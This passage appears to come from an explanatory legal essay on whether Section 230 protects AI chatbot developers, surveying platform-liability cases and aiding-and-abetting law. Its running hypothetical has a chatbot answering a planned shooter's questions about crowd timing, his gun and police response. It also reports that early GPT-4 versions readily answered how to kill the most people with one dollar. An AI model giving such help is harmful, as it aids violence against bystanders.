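# Section 230, AI-Generated Text and Aiding-and-Abetting Liability for Model Developers

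## Two questions American law asks when words cause harm

Congress enacted Section 230 of the Communications Act in 1996. It shields websites, apps and other online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Under the much older rule of aiding and abetting, a person who consciously helps someone else commit a wrong can also be liable for it. Both now arise in disputes over chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Victims of violence have sued the developer, the company that trains the model and offers it to the public, claiming that the chatbot helped the attacker. Congress wrote Section 230 long before such chatbots existed, and courts have only begun to decide whether it covers text that a company's own model generates.

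In a hypothetical case, a man plans to shoot people at a railway station. Over several evenings, he asks a chatbot when the concourse is fullest, how to operate the gun he has bought, and how quickly police responded to earlier attacks. The chatbot answers, he carries out the attack, and the people he wounds sue the chatbot's developer for damages.

The first question is whether Section 230 bars the claim. If it does, the claim fails, however careless the developer was. Otherwise, the victims still have to show that the developer committed a wrong that the law recognises. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), a short brief for members of Congress, explains that liability then depends on whether some other law prohibits the conduct and whether the plaintiff can make out a claim under it. Judges can also reject a claim on the second question without deciding the first,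 as the Supreme Court did in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the plaintiffs claimed that social media companies had aided a terrorist group.

### The text of Section 230

Under § 230(c)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may "be treated as the publisher or speaker of any information" that comes from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information at issue. One company can be both. For example, a newspaper's website has protection for its readers' comments but not for its own reporters' articles.

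Courts ask three questions to decide whether Section 230(c)(1) protects a defendant, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains. Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service? Does the claim seek to hold it liable as a publisher or speaker? Does the claim arise from information that someone else provided? The protection applies only if the answer to all three is yes.

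In the station case, the answer to the first question is almost certainly yes, because courts have read "interactive computer service" broadly enough to include Google, Amazon, libraries and employers who provide computer access. The answer to the second depends on how the victims frame their claim. If they object to what the chatbot told the attacker, they are arguably treating the developer as a speaker. If they object that the developer failed to warn anyone, they may have a better chance. According to the Congressional Research Service, plaintiffs with failure-to-warn claims have had more success in getting around the statute, while claims about flawed product design have had mixed results.

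Most of the argument about chatbots concerns the third question. If the developer is even partly responsible for creating or developing a chatbot's answers, those answers did not come from "another" provider, and § 230(c)(1) does not apply. Courts use several tests to decide how much responsibility is enough. The main test is whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

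A separate provision, § 230(c)(2), protects moderation. A service is not liable for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access to" material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable, or for giving others the technical means to restrict access to it. This might help a developer whose user sues over a blocked account, but it does little against the station victims' complaint that the developer blocked too little.

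Congress also listed, in § 230(e), the laws that Section 230 leaves alone:

- federal criminal law;
- intellectual property law;
- state law that is consistent with Section 230;
- the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which governs wiretapping, and similar state laws;
- certain civil claims and state criminal charges over sex trafficking and prostitution, which Congress added in 2018.

The first and third matter most here. A developer cannot use Section 230 as a defence to federal criminal charges. Victims generally cannot rely on that exception, because most courts that have considered the question have held that Section 230 still bars civil suits based on violations of criminal statutes. Claims for negligence, battery and wrongful death also face an obstacle, because they arise under state law and § 230(e)(3) forbids liability under any state law that is "inconsistent with this section".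 The same clause applies to state criminal law, since the only state charges that Congress expressly exempted are those in the 2018 addition. State prosecutors may therefore have to overcome a Section 230 defence that federal prosecutors do not face.

### Why Congress acted, and how courts read the result

Before 1996, judges applied ordinary defamation law to online services. Under that law, a newspaper, which chooses what it prints, is liable for a libel it repeats as if it had written the libel itself, while a bookshop or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was selling.

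Two early cases fell on opposite sides of this line. CompuServe, an online service, carried a newsletter called *Rumorville*, which an outside firm produced and uploaded without CompuServe having a chance to review it. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), Judge Leisure compared the company to a library and ruled in its favour. Prodigy, a competitor with at least two million subscribers, advertised itself as a family service. Its software screened posts for offensive language, and volunteers and contractors called Board Leaders could delete messages. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on Prodigy's "Money Talk" board, the firm sued Prodigy for libel. Prodigy replied that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Ain held that Prodigy was a publisher because of its "conscious choice, to gain the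 benefits of editorial control".

Together, the rulings meant that a service that tried to remove offensive posts ran a greater legal risk than one that never reviewed posts. Representative Christopher Cox called the Prodigy decision "backward" and, with Representative Ron Wyden, proposed the amendment that became Section 230. The conference report on the final bill said that one of the section's specific purposes was to overrule that decision.

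Congress could have achieved that purpose with a narrow rule that moderation does not turn a service into a publisher. Courts went much further, beginning with a case about a hoax. In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but new posts kept appearing, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

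Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL only as a publisher. Once he had told the company about the posts, he said, it was like a bookseller who knows what is on the shelf. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He reasoned that distributor liability is one kind of publisher liability, and that the statute bars any suit over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. He also thought liability upon notice would defeat the purpose of the law. Anyone who disliked a post could complain about it at no cost, and services would delete such posts because they could be sued for keeping them but not for deleting them. Services would also have a reason not to screen posts, since what they learned could expose them to more suits.

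Other appeals courts largely adopted this reading, although the Congressional Research Service sees signs of a retreat in more recent cases. Zeran remains the starting point for any defendant who invokes Section 230. But a stranger, not AOL, had written all of the posts in that case, which matters for chatbots.

### Who supplies the words in a chatbot's answer

A language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. The developer first trains it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by other people, adjusting the program's internal numbers until its predictions fit that writing well. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on chosen examples and on human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions, keeps to a certain tone and declines some requests. When someone uses the model as a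 chatbot, it works from the user's prompt, the conversation so far and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer or from another company that deploys the model. The model usually chooses each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

Nobody at the company writes or approves the particular answer that the station attacker receives, and that answer usually does not exist anywhere before the model generates it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) stresses that models do not generally copy from any one work, and that they can produce harmful output even when no single text in the training data was problematic. It attributes a model's output to the training data, the way developers trained the system, and random variation. The user's prompt also affects the output, and the American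 Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* includes it in explaining why the law is unclear.

The developer's contribution is easiest to see in what a model refuses to answer. Henderson and colleagues recount that OpenAI's safety team found early versions of GPT-4 would readily respond to a question about how to kill the most people with one dollar. Fine-tuning is one of the main ways a developer changes such behaviour. The attacker supplied the questions and strangers supplied most of the underlying facts, but the developer's choices affected whether the model answered and what form the answer took. Whether that makes the developer "responsible, in part" for the answer is a legal question.

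### Primary and secondary liability

If the victims get past Section 230, they can accuse the developer of committing a wrong of its own (primary liability) or of helping with the attacker's wrong (secondary liability). Plaintiffs often plead both because the two require different proof.

Negligence is the most familiar primary claim. The victims would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their injuries. They might add a product liability claim, arguing that the chatbot was defectively designed or lacked a proper warning. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at the company knew about the attacker. The difficult questions are whether the company owed a duty to strangers at a railway station and whether a court would trace their injuries to the chatbot despite the attacker's intervening decision to shoot.

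An aiding-and-abetting claim rests on the attacker's wrong, which is easy to prove. The victims must then show that the developer gave him knowing and substantial assistance, the test the Supreme Court applied in Taamneh, and carelessness is not enough. This standard is hard to meet when a company's software answers millions of people and no employee reads the conversations as they happen.

Section 230 can bar either kind of claim, whatever the plaintiff calls it. Zeran pleaded negligence, but Wilkinson looked at the substance of his complaint and treated the case as one of defamation. The company's knowledge has very different weight at the two stages. Under Zeran, a service keeps its protection even after it is notified of a harmful post, but in an aiding-and-abetting claim, knowledge is half of what the plaintiff has to prove. If employees had read the station attacker's chats a week before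 the shooting, their knowledge would greatly weaken the developer's defense on the merits without weakening its protection under Zeran's reading of Section 230.

### What an early ruling decides

A civil suit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out the facts as they see them. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiffs should lose even if all those facts are true. If the motion fails, the parties enter discovery, where each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to resolve. Trial, final judgment and appeal follow, though many suits settle first.

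At the motion to dismiss, the judge has seen no evidence. If the station victims allege that the developer's staff had read the attacker's chats, the judge must assume that they had. A ruling for the victims means only that the law might give them a remedy if they prove what they allege, and discovery may show that nobody read the chats. The developer can raise Section 230 again once there is evidence of how the model produced its answers. A ruling for the developer can be equally provisional, since judges often let plaintiffs fix a deficient complaint. Trial judges also don't have to follow each other's rulings on the law.

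In the decision that provoked Congress, Justice Ain ruled on whether Prodigy was a publisher but left open whether it had to pay anything. Five months later, Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop its $200 million suit and not to oppose Prodigy's effort to have the ruling overturned, according to *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), a report from the press-freedom group RCFP.

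Early rulings still have serious practical consequences, and a recent decision has increased them. Meta faces thousands of suits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in young people. When a trial judge held that Section 230 barred only some of the claims, Meta appealed at once. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Federal courts normally allow an appeal only after final judgment, with a narrow exception for rulings that an appeals court could not effectively review later, which can include the denial of a right to avoid trial. Meta argued that it had such a right because § 230(e)(3) says "no cause of action may be brought". The panel read those words as a rule about which state laws Section 230 overrides, and held that the section "merely provides a defense to liability". A trial judge can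 still permit an early appeal, but the judge in this litigation had refused Meta's request for one after an earlier ruling.

Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that smaller services will now have to pay for long lawsuits over claims that Section 230 ultimately bars, and will take down lawful speech to avoid them. That cost is real, but it falls on services that fail to get a suit dismissed at the start. Trial judges can still grant such dismissals, and in April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims that anti-Rohingya posts on Facebook had incited violence in Myanmar (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content*, 2026). Users plainly wrote those posts, whereas a chatbot developer has a less certain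 defence. If it loses the opening motion in a federal court in California, it will probably have to hand over its safety records and internal messages before any appeals court considers whether Section 230 applies.

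## When a platform is responsible for creating content

Courts usually take the three questions about Section 230 from the Ninth Circuit's *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted Yahoo profiles in her name, with nude photographs and her work contact details, and strangers came to her office expecting sex. She complained to Yahoo repeatedly and got no reply. While a local news programme was preparing a report, a Yahoo executive told her the company would deal with the profiles. The profiles were still up about two months later, and she sued.

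The court first considered the kind of service, then whether the claim treated Yahoo as a publisher or speaker, and then the source of the information. Barnes made two claims, which EPIC, a privacy group, describes as negligent undertaking and breach of contract. The negligence claim failed on the second question. Taking down harmful posts is a publisher's job, so a claim that Yahoo did it carelessly treats Yahoo as a publisher. The contract claim survived because anyone who makes a promise may have to keep it, whether or not they are a publisher. The analysis depends on the duty behind a claim, so a plaintiff who sues over a platform's "design" still has to show that the platform could have met its duty without editing or removing what users wrote.

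Step three depends on who was responsible for the "creation or development" of the information. When a user has typed a post, it is usually clear who created it. It is harder to tell whether the website helped develop it, because almost every website does something to its users' posts. If formatting and sorting counted as development, hardly any service would have protection. But Congress would have had no reason to add "development" to "creation" if only typing the words counted.

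### Material contribution and neutral tools

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. Before users could search or post a listing, they had to fill in a profile from set menus. They had to give their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and state their roommate preferences on the same points. The profile ended with an open box for additional comments, where some users wrote that they would live only with people of a certain race or religion. Two fair housing groups sued under the federal Fair Housing Act and California law, which restrict discriminatory questions and statements about housing.

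In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), an eleven-judge Ninth Circuit panel treated the site's menus and its comment box differently. The company had written the menu questions and the permitted answers, and it required users to choose one to use the site. According to a summary of the ruling by EFF, a digital rights group, this made the company something like a co-developer of the preferences users selected. The company was not responsible for the comments, however offensive, because it published them as users wrote them and did not suggest what they should say.

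The company did not lose its protection merely for using menus. According to an account of the ruling on Mondaq, a legal news site, it lost protection because these particular choices were allegedly unlawful and it then used them to limit each person's search results. A dating site can ask about sex and orientation because the law does not forbid choosing a partner on those grounds. An ordinary search engine also keeps its protection when someone uses it to look for a white roommate, because it gives the same help with any search and the user supplies the discriminatory part. The court called such a service a neutral tool.

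The judges drew the material contribution test from this. Under that test, a service does not become the developer of a post by making general improvements to it. The opinion gives the example of an editor who receives a message saying that a named person "did not steal the artwork". The editor can correct the spelling and remain protected. But an editor who deletes the word "not" has created the libel, even though a user typed all the remaining words.

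The company eventually won on other grounds. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit held that the Fair Housing Act does not cover a person's choice of roommate, so the questions had not been unlawful. That decision did not change the 2008 reading of "development," which courts across the country have adopted.

A service can also develop information without changing its wording. Accusearch ran a website called Abika.com that sold, among other things, records of the calls people had made and received. It passed customers' orders to outside researchers, who obtained the records, often by deception, and sent them back for Accusearch to deliver. When the Federal Trade Commission sued, the company said that the researchers had provided the information. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), the Tenth Circuit held that to develop information can mean to bring it into the open, and that a service is responsible if it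 "specifically encourages" what is offensive about the content. Accusearch had done so by soliciting orders for phone records, which are confidential by law, and paying researchers to obtain them. An open message board is different because its owner does not ask for anything unlawful.

The word "encourages" could have covered many websites. TheDirty.com, for example, invited gossip about private individuals. In 2009, anonymous users claimed that Sarah Jones, a high school teacher and a cheerleader for the Cincinnati Bengals, had slept with the team's players and had sexually transmitted infections. Nik Richie, who ran the site, chose which submissions to publish, added mocking remarks beneath the posts about Jones, and refused to take the posts down. The trial judge reasoned that a site becomes responsible for defamatory posts if it invites and then endorses them, and a jury awarded Jones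 $338,000.

In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the Sixth Circuit threw out the award. It held that material contribution means "being responsible for what makes the displayed content allegedly unlawful", and that doing something merely necessary to display the content, such as choosing a post, is not enough. Richie's remarks came after the accusations and added nothing to them, and he could be liable for a remark only if it was unlawful in itself. The submission form prompted users only for what had happened, who was involved, when and where, so it did not require anything false. The court also rejected the idea that encouragement or approval makes a site a developer, because so many sites invite users to be critical. It distinguished the Accusearch case because the company had gone beyond encouragement and paid for exactly the material that was unlawful.

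TheDirty.com and Roommates.com displayed roughly what their users had entered, but two later cases involved companies that turned users' input into something no user had written. Douglas Kimzey, a locksmith in Washington State, sued the review site Yelp over a hostile review and its low star rating. He argued that the stars were Yelp's own statement about his business. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit answered that Yelp had only reduced customers' scores to a single figure, and that the stars did not make the review more damaging than its author had made it.

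In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), honest locksmiths sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo because the companies' search results were full of fraudulent competitors who claimed to have local shops that did not exist. The search engines turned the locations on these businesses' websites into pins on a map. A pin looks more authoritative than text, and some websites gave only a vague location, such as an area code, so the software had to estimate where to put the pin. The D.C. Circuit still held that the companies had not developed the information, because the false locations came from the fraudsters, the map was a way of presenting them, and the software converted honest and dishonest locations in the same way.

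In this line of cases, software is "neutral" if it treats lawful and unlawful input the same way, so that the unlawful part comes from the user. Software can be neutral even if it changes users' input and the company cares what they do with its service. On this basis, the courts in Kimzey and Marshall's Locksmith allowed platforms to transform outsiders' input a good deal. In both cases, however, a reader could trace the harmful element back to a particular outsider, who was the customer who gave one star in Kimzey and the fraudster who invented a shop in Marshall's Locksmith.

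The definition also favours companies whose software promotes harmful posts for commercial reasons. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), Rohingya plaintiffs alleged that Facebook's algorithm promoted hateful posts because people reacted to them, and that the resulting likes and comments taught users to write more of them. They did not allege that Meta preferred hateful posts for their own sake. Judge Nelson's panel held that Meta had not materially contributed to the posts. Rewarding a kind of content is therefore different from requiring it, as Roommates.com did, or paying for it, as Accusearch did, at least when the system rewards whatever attracts attention.

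### How a recommendation became first-party speech

A feed determines who sees a video but doesn't change the video, which is hard to call development under the material contribution test. Since 2024, plaintiffs have also been able to argue that the recommendation is the platform's own speech. They call this first-party speech, a phrase that does not appear in Section 230. A federal appeals court derived the idea from a Supreme Court decision on the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

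In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court did not decide whether the laws were valid and sent both cases back to the lower courts, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. But Justice Kagan's majority opinion supported much of the platforms' position. It described choosing and organising the posts in a collection as "expressive activity of its own". A newspaper's opinion page is the newspaper's expression even if outsiders write every article on it. In a footnote, Kagan said the opinion did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards.

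The Third Circuit took up this reasoning eight weeks later in *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok's For You Page, the stream of videos the app selects for each user, showed ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. Her mother sued, and the trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

The appeals court revived the lawsuit in part. It reasoned that Section 230 protects platforms against suits over someone else's expression but not over their own (the law firm Pospis Law reproduces the passage in *3d Circuit Permits Lawsuit Against TikTok to Proceed; Section 230 Ruled Inapplicable*). Relying on Moody, the court wrote that if a platform's selection is its own speech under the First Amendment, "it follows that doing so amounts to first-party speech under § 230, too" (the blog TeachPrivacy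 quotes the full sentence). The court therefore treated TikTok's recommendation to Nylah, which her mother was suing over, as TikTok's own speech.

The judges did not entirely rule out the older approach. They said TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's content if Nylah had found the video through a search. They also noted that the For You Page took account of a user's age and other characteristics as well as what she did in the app, so the case fell outside Kagan's footnote. The Third Circuit sent the suit back to the trial court. Its reading of Section 230 binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but other courts can disagree with it.

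### Why other courts refused the step

Most courts have held that recommending other people's content does not make a platform responsible for creating it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had shown the group's posts to people likely to support it. The Second Circuit held that "merely arranging and displaying others' content" with an algorithm does not make a platform its developer. It reasoned that publishers have always decided where to place content and whom to show it to, and that using an algorithm to do this very well is still publishing. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2020. It later heard a similar case about Islamic State videos, *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but resolved it without ruling on Section 230.

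Chief Judge Katzmann dissented in part in Force. He was most troubled by Facebook's friend and group suggestions. In his view, a company that proposes that two strangers meet is building a network of people, which goes beyond publishing what either has written.

This distinction came up again in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. The Reverend Clementa Pinckney was one of them, and his daughter claimed that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product because it had radicalised Roof by feeding him racist material. Judge Keenan wrote for the Fourth Circuit that her claims attacked how the algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child*, 2025). *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth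 Circuit (For Now)*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, singles out the court's explanation that she could not show the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another, which editors also do when they choose a front page.

Judge Rushing disagreed on one point, writing that when Facebook recommends that someone join a group or attend an event, the recommendation is "Facebook's own speech, for which it can be held liable". The majority replied that the complaint did not allege that Facebook had steered Roof to a particular hate group, according to MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court refused to take the case in October 2025. The refusal ended the lawsuit, but it is not a ruling on whether the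 lower court was right.

The fullest answer to Anderson came from New York. In May 2022, a teenager who believed that non-white people were deliberately replacing white Americans killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit, Discord, Amazon and other companies whose services he had used. They conceded that the racist posts he read were constitutionally protected and that the companies were not liable for publishing them. But they alleged that the companies had designed addictive products that isolated him and fed him increasingly extreme material.

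In *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a state appeals court dismissed these claims by three votes to two. Justice Lindley wrote that nobody could plausibly say the gunman would have committed murder if he had been addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. The harm depended on what the posts said, so the claims treated the companies as publishers of those posts. He contrasted the case with *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where Section 230 did not bar the claims because Snapchat's own speed display had allegedly led young people to drive recklessly, whatever their messages contained.

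Lindley then argued against Anderson. If recommending a post makes it the platform's own speech, he wrote, a platform would be liable for every libel its algorithm displays. For any company with a feed, that would restore the result in the Prodigy case, which Congress had set out to overrule. He added that the plaintiffs would lose even under Anderson, because the First Amendment protects a recommendation if it is the platform's expression, as Moody suggests. He called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favour. The Third Circuit did not have to address this problem in Anderson because TikTok had not raised the First Amendment.

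Justice Nowak, dissenting, thought this would protect far too much. The laws in Moody regulated which posts platforms had to carry, whereas the Buffalo families were private citizens suing over an injury. If the First Amendment blocked every claim that touches on expression, he argued, a patient could not sue a doctor for failing to explain the risks of an operation. He also rejected the comparison with newspaper editors, because every reader of a newspaper gets the same front page, while one person's feed shows puppies and another's shows white nationalist propaganda, and neither knows what the other sees. In his view, many of the features at issue, such as notifications in the middle of the night and weak parental controls, had nothing to do with anyone's posts. He regarded feeds and videos that play automatically as "creation or development" by the platform.

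New York's highest court ended the case on 23 November 2026 by a vote of four to three, but did not settle this argument. It relied on Section 230 only for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, and only because the plaintiffs had never specified what was addictive about those services, according to Goldman (2026) in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*. Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit won because the gunman's decision to commit murder was too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of their platforms' design. Judge Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, wrote that the state's existing test for "traditional editorial functions" does little to help decide whether the conduct of modern platforms qualifies. The three dissenters would have let the case against those companies proceed, according to Peltz (2026) in *Social media firms not liable for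 the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. The defendants won outright, but Lindley's reading of Section 230 lost some authority because the higher court reached the same result for the largest platforms without adopting it.

### Whether arranging other people's words makes a new statement

The weakest part of Anderson is its inference from Moody that a platform's protected editorial choices are first-party speech. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit’s Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* points out that the First Amendment also protects a platform's decision to host a post. If every protected editorial choice is first-party speech, hosting is too, and Section 230 would cover almost nothing. The First Amendment applies if the platform is expressing itself, while Section 230 applies if someone else provided the information that the plaintiff is suing over. Both conditions can be true at once, as when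 a newspaper expresses itself by printing a reader's letter. McBrien (2024), writing for EPIC in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, doubts the court's reasoning even though he agrees with the outcome.

Courts could reach a similar outcome without the idea of first-party speech by reading "publisher" more narrowly at step two of the Barnes test. All three judges in the Rohingya case thought that the Ninth Circuit's binding precedents read Section 230 too broadly. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge Fletcher, would have limited "publisher" to the kind of traditional editorial decisions that Zeran described, and would have excluded recommendations, according to Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta was opposing the request in June 2026, according to Curley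 (2026), in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

Suppose the station attacker never used a chatbot, but a video app put a stranger's tutorial on his model of gun at the top of his feed. Everyone agrees that the stranger provided the tutorial and the app chose to show it to him. Under Anderson, that choice conveys the app's own message, roughly "this is for you", and the victims can sue over it. Under Force and M.P., the choice is part of publishing the tutorial, and the victims are really suing over what the tutorial taught him. Judge Rushing takes a middle position. She would protect the ranking of videos but not a suggestion that he join a group of people planning attacks, because that suggestion makes sense as a statement even without anything the group's members have written.

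For ordinary feeds, the text of Section 230 supports Force. Congress defined the services it was protecting to include software that can "pick, choose" and "organize" content, which would have been odd if picking and organising forfeited the protection. But Lindley's comparison with defamation is less convincing for dangerous material. A libel is equally false whoever reads it, whereas a choking video is far more dangerous to a ten-year-old than to an adult. A platform that selects the child as its audience therefore arguably contributes to what makes the video harmful, even if it adds no words. Courts that follow Force still treat selecting an audience as part of publishing. None of these judges had to decide what happens when the platform also supplies the words, because in every case a user had written the post or made the video.

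## The arguments over whether Section 230 covers model output

When a user asks a chatbot a question, the developer's model generates the answer, so the developer cannot point to a user who wrote any harmful words in it. Since early 2023, lawyers have disagreed about whether Section 230 still treats that answer as someone else's information.

### The case against protection

The argument against coverage is that Section 230(c)(1) protects a service only for information that another person or company provided, and a language model composes sentences that nobody else has written. On this view, the developer is at least partly responsible for those sentences, which is enough to lose the protection.

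Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, made this argument to a Senate committee as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. He said that the user writes the prompt, but the company selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and chooses its settings, so what ChatGPT or Anthropic's chatbot Claude writes is not the information of "another". Carson accepts that Section 230 may still protect a platform that only hosts AI-written posts. If the station attacker had asked a chatbot for a manifesto and posted it on Facebook, Meta could invoke Section 230 as the host, but in his view the chatbot's developer could not.

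A developer might object that no employee chooses the words in a model's output. Collin Walke, a lawyer quoted in Fortune (Nolan, 2025), accepts that code determines what the user reads but replies that "it's still the platform's code and product".

The two sponsors of Section 230, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, also think it does not cover chatbots. Cox has said that a protected service "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content", and that if ChatGPT creates something that a plaintiff later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* quotes these remarks and reports, with some surprise, that Wyden agrees. Cox took the same position in a Marketplace interview, *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*.

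Hostility towards the industry probably doesn't explain Cox's view, since in 2023 he was a director of NetChoice, the trade group that fought the Florida and Texas laws in Moody. But judges interpret the words that Congress enacted, and they seldom give much weight to what a sponsor says about them decades later. The sponsors were also less definite in a joint article. Wyden and Cox (2023) compared the arrival of AI to standing on the shore of a "great uncharted ocean" in 1995, and wrote that legislators would need new answers.

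Cox's formula is also stricter than the one courts use. He would deny protection to a service that contributed to the content at all, whereas courts applying the material contribution test consider only whether it contributed to the unlawful part. Carson shows that a developer contributes to every answer its model gives, but not that it contributed the unlawful part of any particular answer, which a plaintiff must also show under the courts' test.

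Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar then at the University of North Carolina, argued in an early article that because a model helps compose its answers, its developer is a co-creator of, or material contributor to, whatever is wrong with them. His argument is persuasive when the model invents something harmful, but weaker when the harmful part was already in the prompt or on a web page that the model summarised. Perault debates Jess Miers, the best-known defender of Section 230 protection for model output, in Lawfare's podcast *Does Section 230 Protect ChatGPT?*

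### Justice Gorsuch's question in Gonzalez v. Google

The Supreme Court took up a related question in a case about YouTube's video recommendations. In 2015, Islamic State (ISIS) gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in Paris, including Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student. Her family sued Google, claiming that YouTube had helped the group, in part by recommending its videos. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred most of the claims, reasoning that YouTube's algorithms were neutral tools.

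At oral argument in February 2023, Justice Gorsuch used AI to test that idea. He began with the statute's definition covering providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and treated those activities as protected. Then he asked Eric Schnapper, the family's lawyer, about activities that go further. "Artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today," he said, adding that such content would go beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting and "is not protected".

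Henderson and colleagues count Gorsuch among those who have suggested that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. His remark is more tentative in the Supreme Court's official transcript. He introduced it as his understanding of Schnapper's argument, and his next words were "let's assume that's right". He asked whether even a neutral algorithm can generate content of its own and, if so, whether the Ninth Circuit should reconsider the case. Schnapper admitted that this was not his theory, then agreed with it.

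Gorsuch raised the point again with Malcolm Stewart, who argued for the federal government. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Gonzalez v. Google Oral Argument*, he asked whether it was fair to summarize Stewart's position as holding that a company is responsible for content it generates, "by neutral rules or not". Stewart did not dispute that part of the summary, but he disagreed with Gorsuch's reading of the definition of an interactive computer service. In Stewart's view, a company that picks or digests content still meets the definition, but its protection covers only information from other people.

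This disagreement could matter a good deal for chatbots. If Section 230 protects digesting itself, a developer can argue that a chatbot's summary of a web page is a protected digest. If Stewart is right, the definition only makes the developer eligible for protection, and the developer must still show that someone else provided the information.

Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, conceded that a website has no protection for its own statements. She described a continuum from a heading such as "Up next", which she considered part of publishing, to an endorsement in which the site adopts a video's message. Schnapper conceded that a search engine is not liable for a snippet calling John Doe a shoplifter, because it "didn't write that". The lawyers agreed on the two extremes, but none of them had to argue whether a company "writes" what its model generates.

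The Supreme Court never answered Gorsuch's question. On 18 May 2023, it ruled in *Taamneh* that a nearly identical set of allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting. In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, a three-page unsigned opinion issued the same day, the Court said the Gonzalez complaint seemed to fail for the same reason. It declined to address how Section 230 applies to a complaint that appeared to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief", set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Taamneh*. A justice's questions at argument are not binding, so lower courts have no guidance from the Supreme Court on the point.

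### The case for protection

Miers published the fullest defence a month after the argument, in the Techdirt article *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She was then legal advocacy counsel at the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) called her case persuasive. She made three main arguments.

Her first argument is that the user creates the content. ChatGPT writes nothing until someone prompts it, so it is "entirely driven by third-party input". She compares it to the open comment box on Roommates.com. In a reply to a reader, she called this the strongest argument for protection, but wrote "who knows" about an AI that acts "entirely on its own, absent any human prompting". The same reader then asked who the creator would be if a model's output became its next prompt. That question is hard to answer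 for an AI agent that carries out a long task after one short instruction.

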